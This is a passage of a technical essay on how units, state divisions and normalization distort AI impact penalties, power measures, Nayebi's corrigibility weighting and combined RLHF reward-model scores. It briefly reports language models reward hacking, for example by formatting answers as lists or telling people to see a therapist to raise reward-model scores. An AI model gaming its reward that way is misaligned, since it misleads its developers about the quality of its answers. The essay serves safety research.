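| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| "Left, intact" split into ten | 11 | 13 | 0.85 |
| "Left, broken" split into ten | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Original, plus 96 states the robot can never reach | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The last row shows that the designer can change even the normalizer |S|. The robot can't change |S| by acting, but the designer can increase it by listing impossible states, which shrinks every penalty.

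Splitting states can do more damage than changing the unit of a reward function, because it can reverse which of two actions has the larger penalty. A change of unit multiplies all penalties under that function by the same number, which preserves their order. Suppose there is a red vase and a blue one, and ignore where the robot stands. Breaking either has a penalty of 0.5. If the camera records ten directions for the intact red vase, there are 22 states. Breaking the red vase loses 20 of them, a penalty of 0.91, while breaking the blue one loses 11, which is still a penalty of 0.5. If the camera records the blue vase's direction instead, breaking the blue vase has the larger penalty.

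Giving each of the ten new states a tenth of the original weight would undo the effect, but the designer would then have to decide which division of states was the right one to start from. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, since people value access to some states much more than to others. They also suggest using a set of representative states, because computing reachability between all pairs of states is feasible only in gridworlds. Both suggestions are sensible, and both replace a count that looks neutral with a judgment about what matters.

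### The discount as a hidden unit of time

The discount factor also affects the ratio between penalties. In the original two rooms, the penalty is (1 + γ)/4 for smashing the vase and (1 − γ)(1 + γ)/4 for walking. The penalty for smashing is therefore 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty for walking, which is 2 times when γ is 0.5, 10 times when it is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. When γ is 1, walking has no penalty.

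A discount factor applies per step, so its effect also depends on how long a step is. If the designer divides every step into ten shorter ones and leaves γ at 0.9, the reachability of the other room falls from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. Replacing γ with its tenth root, about 0.99, would keep it at 0.9. Setting γ to 1 removes the dependence on step length, but then a detour of one step and a detour of a thousand steps have the same effect on reachability.

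### Rewards between 0 and 1

Drawing auxiliary rewards from the range between 0 and 1 fixes much less than using probabilities does, although the two look similar. In the dissertation, Turner studies the AUP penalty through attainable utility distance. For two actions, this is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the absolute difference between the values attainable afterwards. A penalty based on randomly drawn functions estimates this average.

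With rewards between 0 and 1, the distance is below 1/(1 − γ). If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the distance between them is less than 1, so easily reversible moves get small penalties. Turner also defines a normalized version, which multiplies the distance by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1.

That factor removes the effect of the horizon's length but not the effect of the reward's unit. A designer could stay within the allowed range and still draw all rewards from between 0.45 and 0.55. Every difference, and therefore every penalty, would then be a tenth of what it is when rewards are drawn from the full range.

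Turner's measure of an agent's power, written POWER, depends on the same convention. It is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, over which the agent has no control, and the first factor turns the rest into a weighted average of future rewards. Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. In a dead end, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

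Replacing every R by cR + b changes POWER to c · POWER + b, so POWER is measured on an interval scale. If rewards are drawn between 9 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the two values become 9.5 and 9.67. The second state still has 0.17 more POWER than the first, but it no longer has a third more. POWER, too, depends on how the designer divides states. If the dead end is split into ten states among which the agent can move freely and stay, its POWER rises from 0.5 to 10/11 (about 0.91).

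Turner notes that POWER is sensitive to the distribution of rewards, and that a distribution with all its reward in the dead end gives the dead end the most POWER. The main theorems consider every way of reassigning rewards among the states, so they don't rely on one distribution. If one state's options include a copy of another's, at least as many reassignments give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. This conclusion holds under any change of unit or zero, but it treats states as interchangeable, so it depends on how the designer has divided the environment into states.

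### Probabilities of possible worlds

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* bounds the task's utility for a different reason, to keep success from outweighing a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein also want near-maximum performance to be fairly easy to achieve so, unlike the top of a range for random rewards, the top of this range means roughly that the AI has done its job.

One of their proposals for the impact penalty also uses probabilities. The designer picks millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and groups together possible worlds in which all the variables agree. The penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any group. It can't exceed 1, although their general scheme calls for a penalty without an upper limit.

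Irrelevant detail makes this penalty smaller, which is the opposite of the problem with relative reachability. Suppose the AI raises the chance of a factory fire from 0 to 50 percent. With two groups, fire and no fire, the penalty is 0.5. If the designer splits each group into ten equally likely ones, using details the AI doesn't affect, each probability changes by only 0.05. With billions of variables, the penalty for a fire could be practically zero.

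Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum might also work, and one of them, half the sum of all the differences, solves this problem. It is 0.5 both before and after the division, because the probabilities of the ten new groups add up to that of the old one. In relative reachability, however, each new state counts as much as the state it was split from.

### What a fixed range adds

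Scaling a quantity to lie between 0 and 1 expresses each value as a position between two end points, such as two fifths of the way from freezing to boiling. That position is only as informative as the end points, and the scaling doesn't make ratios of the values meaningful.

For random auxiliary rewards, the end points of the range are set by convention, so a loss of 0.1 per step has no meaning beyond that convention. Losses can still be compared between states, but this doesn't require the range, because a single reward function has the same unit in every state. For reachability, 0 means that the target state can never be reached and 1 means that the agent is already there, and the designer chose neither end point. If an action lowers the chance of ever getting an intact vase from 0.9 to 0, that means the same in any state. Comparing averages over all target states is still partly a matter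 of convention, because although each term is meaningful, the average depends on which states are listed and how they are weighted.

### Comparing one person's power with another's

The same question arises between people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that tries to increase people's power instead of maximizing a reward for a task. They define a possible goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability p that the person would achieve it, given the person's habits, mistakes and beliefs about others. The person's power is then

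log₂ X, where X is the sum of p² over all possible goals.

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or one bit of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so four goals with a 50 percent chance each give only X = 1, or zero bits.

Heitzig and Potham chose probabilities partly because they can be compared between people. A 60 percent chance of reaching a doctor is the same chance for anyone, whereas one person's utility function may have a larger unit than another's. Because no probability exceeds 1, there also can't be a "utility monster", a person whose unlimited utility outweighs everyone else's. The same chance may still matter more to one person than to another. Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave that difference out, because people's actual goals change and are hard to identify.

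To combine different people's power, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X over everyone small. If two people each have one bit of power, X = 2 for both and the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises that person's term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other gains. The robot's behaviour must also stay the same if a new uncertainty multiplies everyone's probabilities by a common factor.

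Describing one person's goals more finely changes that person's X but not anyone else's, so it does not scale every X by a common factor. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose between two outcomes, but the robot's model divides each of Ann's into ten variants, and Ann can bring about all of them. Ann then has X = 20 and Ben has X = 2. Removing one of Ann's two original outcomes raises the sum by 1/10 − 1/20 = 0.05, while removing one of Ben's raises it by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The robot would protect Ann's choice a tenth as strongly as Ben's, only because its model describes Ann's outcomes in more detail.

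The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the logarithmic formula from a list of axioms. One axiom is that adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, which avoids the problem with impossible states in relative reachability. Another is that the power of independent parts must add up. For the ten tools, the formula gives 10 bits for the 1,024 reachable states, and ruining a tool removes exactly one bit, whichever tools are already broken.

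A third axiom makes power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. A robot could replace one of a person's options with an equally attainable one without lowering the person's power. Krakovna and colleagues had raised this objection to an older measure, empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged. Relative reachability reflects the loss because it is calculated from the reachability of each state separately.

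The axioms determine the formula but not the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in 2026 that the list can distort the result if it contains many more variations of some goals than of others. They suggested making every state of the world model a goal instead. This removes the need to choose a list separately, but the list then changes whenever someone refines the model, which is why they had advised against single-state goals in 2025.

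The approach has been tested in a gridworld where a locked door blocks a person's way. Every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't require any comparison between people.

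## Adding penalties from several value functions

Most of the workshop examples use a single auxiliary function, but AUP adds up the penalties from several. The mild-action normalizer works for this sum only if all the functions are rescaled by the same factor. That assumption is reasonable for the random functions in the gridworlds, but less so for a use that Turner and colleagues suggest for later agents. Designers would train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and would keep the learned value functions as auxiliary functions for a more ambitious task. Nothing guarantees that the three reward functions have comparable units.

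Give the workshop robot a second auxiliary function, which pays the share of the floor that is clean. Cutting the steel plate lowers the tools value from 10 to 8 and leaves the floor value at 10. Dividing the summed penalties by the summed values of doing nothing gives a pooled ratio of

(2 + 0) / (10 + 10) = 0.1.

Multiplying the floor rewards by 9 lowers the ratio from 0.1 to 2/(10 + 90) = 0.02. This makes the damage to the tools look five times smaller, even though cutting the plate doesn't affect the floor. Multiplying the tools rewards by 9 instead raises the ratio to 18/(90 + 10) = 0.18, and multiplying both by 9 leaves it at 0.1. The pooled ratio therefore stays the same when both rewards change units by the same factor, but can change when they are rescaled separately.

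The designer could instead divide each function's penalty by that function's own normalizer Nᵢ and average the results:

(1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Nᵢ(s).

If Nᵢ is the value of doing nothing, separate units cancel but separate shifts don't. If Nᵢ is a difference, such as the effect of a mild action on function i, both cancel. In the table, the mild action is cleaning the saw, which now also drips some oil, so that both values fall by 0.1:

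| Change to the rewards | Pooled, by value of doing nothing | Averaged, by value of doing nothing | Pooled, by mild action | Averaged, by mild action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| Floor times 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 | 10 |
| Tools times 9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 18 | 10 |
| Floor plus 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tools plus 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |

Only the average of ratios of differences stays meaningful in every row of the table, but it is more sensitive than a pooled ratio to value functions that the mild action barely affects. Suppose an action lowers the tools value by 2 and the floor value by 0.1, while the mild action, cleaning the saw, lowers them by 0.1 and 0.001. The pooled ratio is 2.1/0.101, or about 21. The average is (20 + 100)/2 = 60, and most of it comes from the floor, which the first action hardly affected. If cleaning the saw doesn't affect the floor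 value at all, the average is undefined, while the pooled ratio is still 21. With 30 random functions, the mild action is quite likely to have almost no effect on at least one.

Taking the average also means comparing the two functions, because it counts the effect of cleaning on the tools as exactly as serious as its effect on the floor. The designer may never have considered whether that is true.

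### Why some comparison is necessary

Economists have a theorem about this. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could rank its options using only the rankings of its members. The conditions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). With auxiliary functions in place of people and actions in place of options, they are:

- The rule produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the values happen to be.
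- If one action is better than another under every function, the rule ranks it higher.
- The ranking of two actions depends only on how the functions evaluate those two.
- No function is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four if there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one.

Arrow's rules use only rankings. Values on an interval scale also carry information about the relative size of differences, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for them if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. He makes this point in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). Formally, the lack of comparability means that separate rescaling, which replaces each Qᵢ by cᵢQᵢ + bᵢ with a different cᵢ and bᵢ for each function, must not affect the ranking.

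Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the reason. Comparing the size of two differences under one function takes at least three options, and the third condition allows the rule to consider only two. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show the same thing algebraically. A positive affine transformation can map any two unequal values to any other two in the same order. For example, 0.005x + 9.95 keeps 10 at 10 and moves 8 to 9.99. When the rule considers only two actions, a loss of 2 and a loss of 0.01 are therefore the same loss in different units. The rule can use only the order of the values, so Arrow's theorem applies.

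With two functions, one has to dominate. Suppose we start from an action that leaves both values at 10 and compare it with actions that raise the tools value and lower the floor value. By stretching each scale around 10, we can turn a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 into any other gain and loss. Since rescaling can't change the ranking, these actions must be all better than the starting action, all worse or all equally good. They can't all be equally good, because then an action with values 11 and 9 would be as good as one with values 12 and 9.5, which is better under both functions. So either the tools function decides every such conflict or the floor function does. Shifting the zeros extends this result to every other starting point, and swapping gains and losses extends it to the opposite conflicts. With more functions, a similar argument repeatedly divides the deciding group until it contains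 a single function.

Blackorby and Bossert also state that if small changes in values can't cause abrupt changes in the ranking, the only rule left is to follow one function and ignore the others. If the rule must also treat the functions alike, no rule is possible. Equal treatment seems natural for random auxiliary functions, since none of them deserves priority.

### What carries over to penalties

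The theorem doesn't apply directly to AUP, because an impact penalty always adds the option of doing nothing, which sets a zero for each function. A designer could use this zero by multiplying the penalties instead of adding them. Changing the functions' units separately would then multiply every action's total by the same number and leave their order unchanged. But a product is zero whenever one factor is zero, so the robot could wreck every tool without a penalty as long as it kept the floor clean.

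Adding the penalties requires a way to convert between their units. Roberts reports the matching result for people, which d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977. If only differences in utility can be compared between people, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums. A penalty therefore needs one weight per auxiliary function, but the functions' zeros don't have to match.

The designer doesn't need to know the weights exactly. Sen's example is that we can be sure the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put everyone's utilities on one precise scale. Suppose a new job in the workshop can be done by sawing or by grinding, for the same reward:

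| Action | Tools value | Floor value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Saw | 8 | 9 |
| Grind | 9 | 6 |

Sawing loses one more unit of tools value than the alternative, but three fewer units of floor value. Its weighted penalty is therefore smaller as long as a unit of tools value counts for less than three units of floor value. A designer who is confident that this rate is between a half and two doesn't need a more exact figure to tell which penalty is smaller.

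### Range and variance

Without such a judgment, the designer can derive the weights from the values themselves. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) studies this approach for people who are unsure which moral theory is right and want to weight each theory's scores by how likely the theory is to be right. The scores are on interval scales with no common unit, so the formal problem is the same as the designer's.

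Range normalization divides a function's values by the distance between the best and the worst option. Variance normalization divides them by the standard deviation σ. Applied to a penalty, the two terms for function i are

|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / (max Qᵢ − min Qᵢ) and |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / σᵢ,

where σᵢ² is the average of (Qᵢ − mean of Qᵢ)² over the options. Both denominators are differences, so they survive separate changes of unit and zero.

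In the example, the ranges are 2 for tools and 4 for the floor. The range-normalized penalty is 2/2 + 1/4 = 1.25 for sawing and 1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5 for grinding, so the robot saws. Now suppose it could also open the water main, which would ruin two tools and the entire floor, for values of 8 and 0. This earns no reward and has by far the largest penalty, so the robot never does it. But the floor's range grows from 4 to 10, and the order of the other two actions reverses:

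| Options available | Saw, range | Grind, range | Saw, variance | Grind, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, saw, grind | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.04 | 3.58 |
| The same, plus the water main | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.67 | 2.23 |

The two methods thus avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the condition that the ranking of two actions depends on those two alone. The result resembles the huge contract in equation 5 that the robot never signs, and it similarly gives a robot whose goal is to grind an incentive to keep the water main within reach.

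Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject any method that normalizes separately in each decision, partly because it produces cycles. They consider three theories with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which score the options A, B and C like this:

| Probability of the theory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalizing makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the option favored by theories with more total probability wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

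Their more important objection is that normalizing each decision separately makes every decision equally important under every theory. A robot would get the same spread of penalties in a state where it can at worst scratch a tool as in one where it can burn down the workshop. They therefore average the range or variance over all the sets of options that a decision-maker might face. They weight these sets by the probabilities that the decision-maker assigned before learning anything, because later probabilities would change with each decision. A designer who computed the normalizer this way before deployment would also prevent the robot from changing it by keeping the water main open. In practice, it is difficult to estimate how values vary over everything that might happen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are looking for the correct standard, but an agent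 needs a procedure it can carry out.

### The case for variance

Range normalization uses only each function's highest and lowest values, so it gives great influence to functions that put nearly every option at one of two levels. In one example, Sophie has 99 percent confidence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Lying to a murderer at the door would save her family. After range normalization, the lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if the absolutist theory had a probability of only 0.000001 percent.

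Auxiliary functions can differ in the same way. Suppose one function gives 50 of 100 options a value of 0 and the other 50 a value of 1, depending on whether the off-switch works. Another gives 49 options a value of 0.49, 49 a value of 0.51, one a value of 0 and one a value of 1. Both functions have a range of 1, but a typical difference is 1 under the first and 0.02 under the second, so the first has 50 times the influence in an ordinary choice. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are 0.5 and about 0.07, changes the typical differences to 2 and 0.28 and reduces the ratio from 50 to about 7.

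Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments, both based on the idea that equally probable theories should have "equal say". In the geometric argument, a theory's scores for three options are the coordinates of a point in space. A theory that gives every option the same score lies on the line where the coordinates are equal, and a theory's distance from this line measures how much it can influence the decision. Ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, which leads to variance normalization. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right choice.

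In the other argument, we add a tiny amount of probability to one theory without knowing how the rest is distributed. The chance that this changes which of two options we choose is proportional to the gap between them under the theory. If it does, the improvement by the theory's own standard is proportional to the same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the argument supports using the average absolute gap instead. Variance is the only method that both arguments can support, which is the main reason given for preferring it.

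### Objections to variance

Armstrong worked with all three on the problem and came to a different view in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Listing an option twice changes the variance but not the range. Suppose the grinder has ten speeds that all damage the workshop equally, and the robot counts each speed as an option. Under variance normalization, the penalty becomes 5.66 for sawing and 5.48 for grinding, so the robot now grinds. Under range normalization, the penalties remain 1.25 and 1.5, so it still saws.

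Details that don't affect any of the value functions cause the same problem. Armstrong's examples are the colour of the ink in a proposal and whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder than expected. The variance changes if the agent can make its plans depend on such details, so the designer can't safely leave them out of the model. Armstrong considers this a big worry and notes that range normalization, "simplistic though it is", has all the desirable properties that distinguish the methods compared in the post. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require weights on the options, and suitable weights would solve the problem of the ten speeds. But the designer then has to choose the weights, much as with the states in relative reachability.

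One reader of Armstrong's post objected that normalizing by the range makes behaviour depend on extremely remote possibilities. They suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, which is in effect the mild-action normalizer with a dollar as the mild action. This shares that normalizer's weakness, because a theory under which money has almost no value would get an enormous weight. The reader proposed replacing the dollar with a small share of everything one owns. For the robot, that would mean averaging over many mild actions, so that each auxiliary function's value changes under at least some of them.

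Another comment pointed out that an agent usually can't evaluate every possible policy, which favours normalizing by variance. A sample of a few hundred random policies gives a fair estimate of the standard deviation, but it may not include the best or worst policy.

Learned values add a problem for both methods. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a function unchanged if it is exactly constant over the options, since it can't affect the decision. But a learned estimate of a constant function is rarely constant. Its range and standard deviation come only from small random errors, and normalizing gives these errors as much influence as the real differences under other functions.

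The principle of equal say is also debatable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that some theories may have higher stakes. The objection seems stronger for auxiliary functions that a designer has chosen on purpose, since someone who adds one function for the off-switch and another for the floor probably doesn't want them to have equal influence. Normalizing is still useful here, because the designer can then multiply the normalized terms by explicit, unitless weights.

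### Strict priority

A designer can also avoid the effects of separate rescaling by ranking the functions by priority. The agent compares actions by the first function and uses the next one only to break ties. This rule depends only on the order of values under each function, so changing a function's unit or zero does not affect it. It is consistent with Sen's theorem because the first function is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Blackorby and Bossert's stricter result excludes the rule only by requiring that small changes have no abrupt effects.

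Strict priority allows no trade-offs. If the tools value comes first, the robot grinds, because grinding leaves a tools value of 9 and sawing leaves 8. It would still grind if sawing left 8.999 and grinding destroyed the whole floor. If all penalties come before the task reward, the robot does nothing unless some useful action has a penalty of exactly zero under every function.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses priority to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic version, an assistant chooses once between acting without permission, waiting for a human's approval and switching itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

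| Term | Rewards or penalizes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | waiting for approval | −1 to 1 |
| U₂ | changing whether the off-switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃ | telling the truth | −1 or 1 |
| U₄ | impact, measured by a version of AUP | −1 to 0 |
| U₅ | success at the task | −B to B |

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅. Nayebi also requires gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

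α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The conditions follow from how much each term can change. Lying lowers U₃ by 2, which loses 2α₃. The assistant could gain at most α₄ from a lower impact and 2Bα₅ from the task. Doubling both sides of the second condition shows that the loss is always larger than the gain. Nayebi proves that an assistant with these weights always waits, tells the truth, keeps the switch working and has no measured impact, and pursues the task only within those limits.

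This construction needs an upper bound on task utility and a lower bound on nonzero penalties, because if either were missing, no finite weights would be large enough. For example, let B be 1 and c be 0.01, and take the weights 700, 402, 401, 400 and 1, which satisfy all three conditions. At a weight of 400, an action with an impact of 0.01 loses 4, while the task can add at most 2. If task utility had no upper bound, some task would add 5, and the assistant would accept the impact. If nonzero penalties had no lower bound, the assistant could find an action with an impact of 0.001, which would lose 0.4 and gain up to 2.

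The gaps also depend on the units of utility. Multiplying the task utility by 100 raises B to 100, so α₄ has to exceed 20,000 instead of 200. True strict priority wouldn't require any adjustment. Priority also applies only between the five terms. Within U₄, Nayebi averages the changes in several auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, so the unit of each reward still matters.

Impact is normally a continuous quantity, so c may be tiny. Nayebi proposes rounding every nonzero penalty up to the next multiple of a step ε. With ε at 0.01, an impact of 0.0001 counts as 0.01, and the weights above are large enough again. But the assistant will then give up any amount of task success to avoid the slightest measurable effect. Nayebi also suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold τ and penalizing only the excess. Harmless actions then go unpenalized, but an impact just above τ still has an arbitrarily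 small penalty, so a designer would have to combine the threshold with rounding to restore the gap.

Learned terms have to be extremely accurate. Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a multiple of the errors in the learned utility and in planning. With the weights above and perfect planning, the total utility must be correct to within about 0.005 to guarantee a failure probability below 1 percent. That total is about 1,100 when the assistant behaves well, so the permitted error is around five parts in a million. Larger weights don't help much because they also magnify the terms' errors.

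Over several steps, it is not enough for each term to have a bound, because the agent can accept a loss now for the sake of many later rewards. Nayebi's theorem for this case assumes that every safety margin exceeds

2γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

The margin for impact is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄ because c is at most 1. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, that is, if γ is below 1/9. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, γ must be below about 0.001, and an agent with a discount factor that low practically ignores everything after its current step.

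## Combining learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers of language models also have to add up learned scores that lack a common unit. The scores come from reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. One reward model may score helpfulness and another harmlessness, and the developers then train the language model to get a high total. They can often do without reward models where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still relies on them for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

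### Fitting scores to comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, converts a difference in scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Training adjusts the scores r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply that annotators prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time.

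Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73 percent. The formula contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that r(x,y) + b(x) therefore fits the data exactly as well as r(x,y). The added amount b(x) can differ for every prompt, much like a shaping potential that depends on the starting state, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. If an answer about locks has a harmlessness score of 1 and an answer about medicines has a score of 2, we can't conclude that the second is safer.

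The data determine the unit only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. Under that assumption, doubling all scores would change the prediction for a pair with a gap of 1 from 73 to 88 percent. The unit therefore reflects how consistently people choose, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake. A gap of 2.2 means 90 percent of choices favour one answer, whether the other is slightly rude or explains how to make a poison. If more careful annotators judged the same pairs, they would agree more often and the gaps would grow.

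### What the KL penalty ignores

Developers usually train the language model to maximize

expected r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. It is a pure number, so β is an amount of reward, like λ when the impact penalty is a pure number. The best policy has a known form:

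π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

Adding b(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to x by the same factor, e^(b(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The same is true for a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, even if each score has its own b(x). Adding b(x) also doesn't change which of several answers to one prompt scores highest.

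Multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because cr/β = r/(β/c). If two answers are equally likely under π₀, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 2.7 times the probability of the second. Doubling the scores or halving β raises this ratio to 7.4. Rescaling only one of the two rewards also changes their relative weight, and adjusting β can't undo that change.

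Whether an answer passes a fixed harm threshold depends on b(x). Suppose the harmlessness model scores a refusal to explain lock-picking at 1 and a full explanation at −1, and the developer blocks every answer below 0. Adding 2 to both scores fits the comparisons equally well, but now the explanation passes. A limit on average harmlessness over many prompts has a similar problem, because the average score shifts with the average of b(x).

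### Measuring from a reference answer

A developer can remove b(x) by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues do this and then apply a curve:

u(x,y) = ln σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability of that preference is σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry formula. If training maximizes the log of this probability, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, this is the same as sampling from π₀ and keeping only good answers.

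The curve is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. Training on the raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the probability ratio of the second answer to the first by ten. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, since a reward model can hardly measure such small differences in quality reliably.

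The curve also changes what a sum of two scores means. Consider these two answers:

| | Beats the helpfulness reference | Beats the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw gaps | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Second answer | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The answers have equal raw sums because an excellent score on one property makes up for a mediocre score on the other. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the transformed sum favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8. This interpretation assumes that judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and answer.

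Adjusting β can no longer cancel the effect of changing the scores' unit. Doubling the raw scores and β together would leave training on raw scores unchanged, but here it lowers the factor from 1.8 to 1.6. Although a probability has a fixed scale, the developer computes it from scores whose size depends on the assumed noise.

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues used public comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters on half of these comparisons, then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with several values of β. For harmlessness, the reference was a variant of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the score that 85 percent of answers fall below, estimated from 64 answers per prompt sampled from the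 starting model. Training the model doesn't change either reference.

Models trained on transformed scores gave better answers than those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The models trained on raw scores also relied more on tricks that raise the reward model's score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist or lawyer. When training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers counted an answer as a win only if it exceeded the starting model's median on both. The sum of transformed scores won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores.

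They also tried each half of the method alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, as expected, because r_ref(x) is just another b(x). Applying the curve with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than using raw scores. They explain this by saying that a constant reference is "fundamentally not meaningful" when b(x) is arbitrary, and that 0 may be too high or too low. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

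### Curves with a fixed zero

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, do use a fixed threshold, τ. Their curve follows the Inada conditions, an economist's description of how people value a good: each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and the first units are worth the most. With the settings they chose, it is

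ln(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and 2(r − τ) below it, with τ = 0.

They apply it only to harmlessness and add the raw helpfulness score. Take two answers with harmlessness scores of 3 and 1:

| Version of the harmlessness scores | Scores | After the curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | 1.39 and 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Minus 4 for this prompt | −1 and −3 | −2 and −6 | 4 |
| Times 10 | 30 and 10 | 3.43 and 2.40 | 1.04 |

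Suppose the less harmless answer is more helpful by 1 point. With the original scores, this outweighs the gap of 0.69. Subtracting 4 from the harmlessness scores fits the comparisons equally well but widens the gap to 4, so the more harmless answer gets the higher combined score. In the last row, the unit grows tenfold but the gap grows only by half, whereas below the threshold the gap would also grow tenfold. The unit therefore affects how much more weight the curve gives to avoiding harm than to becoming even more harmless.

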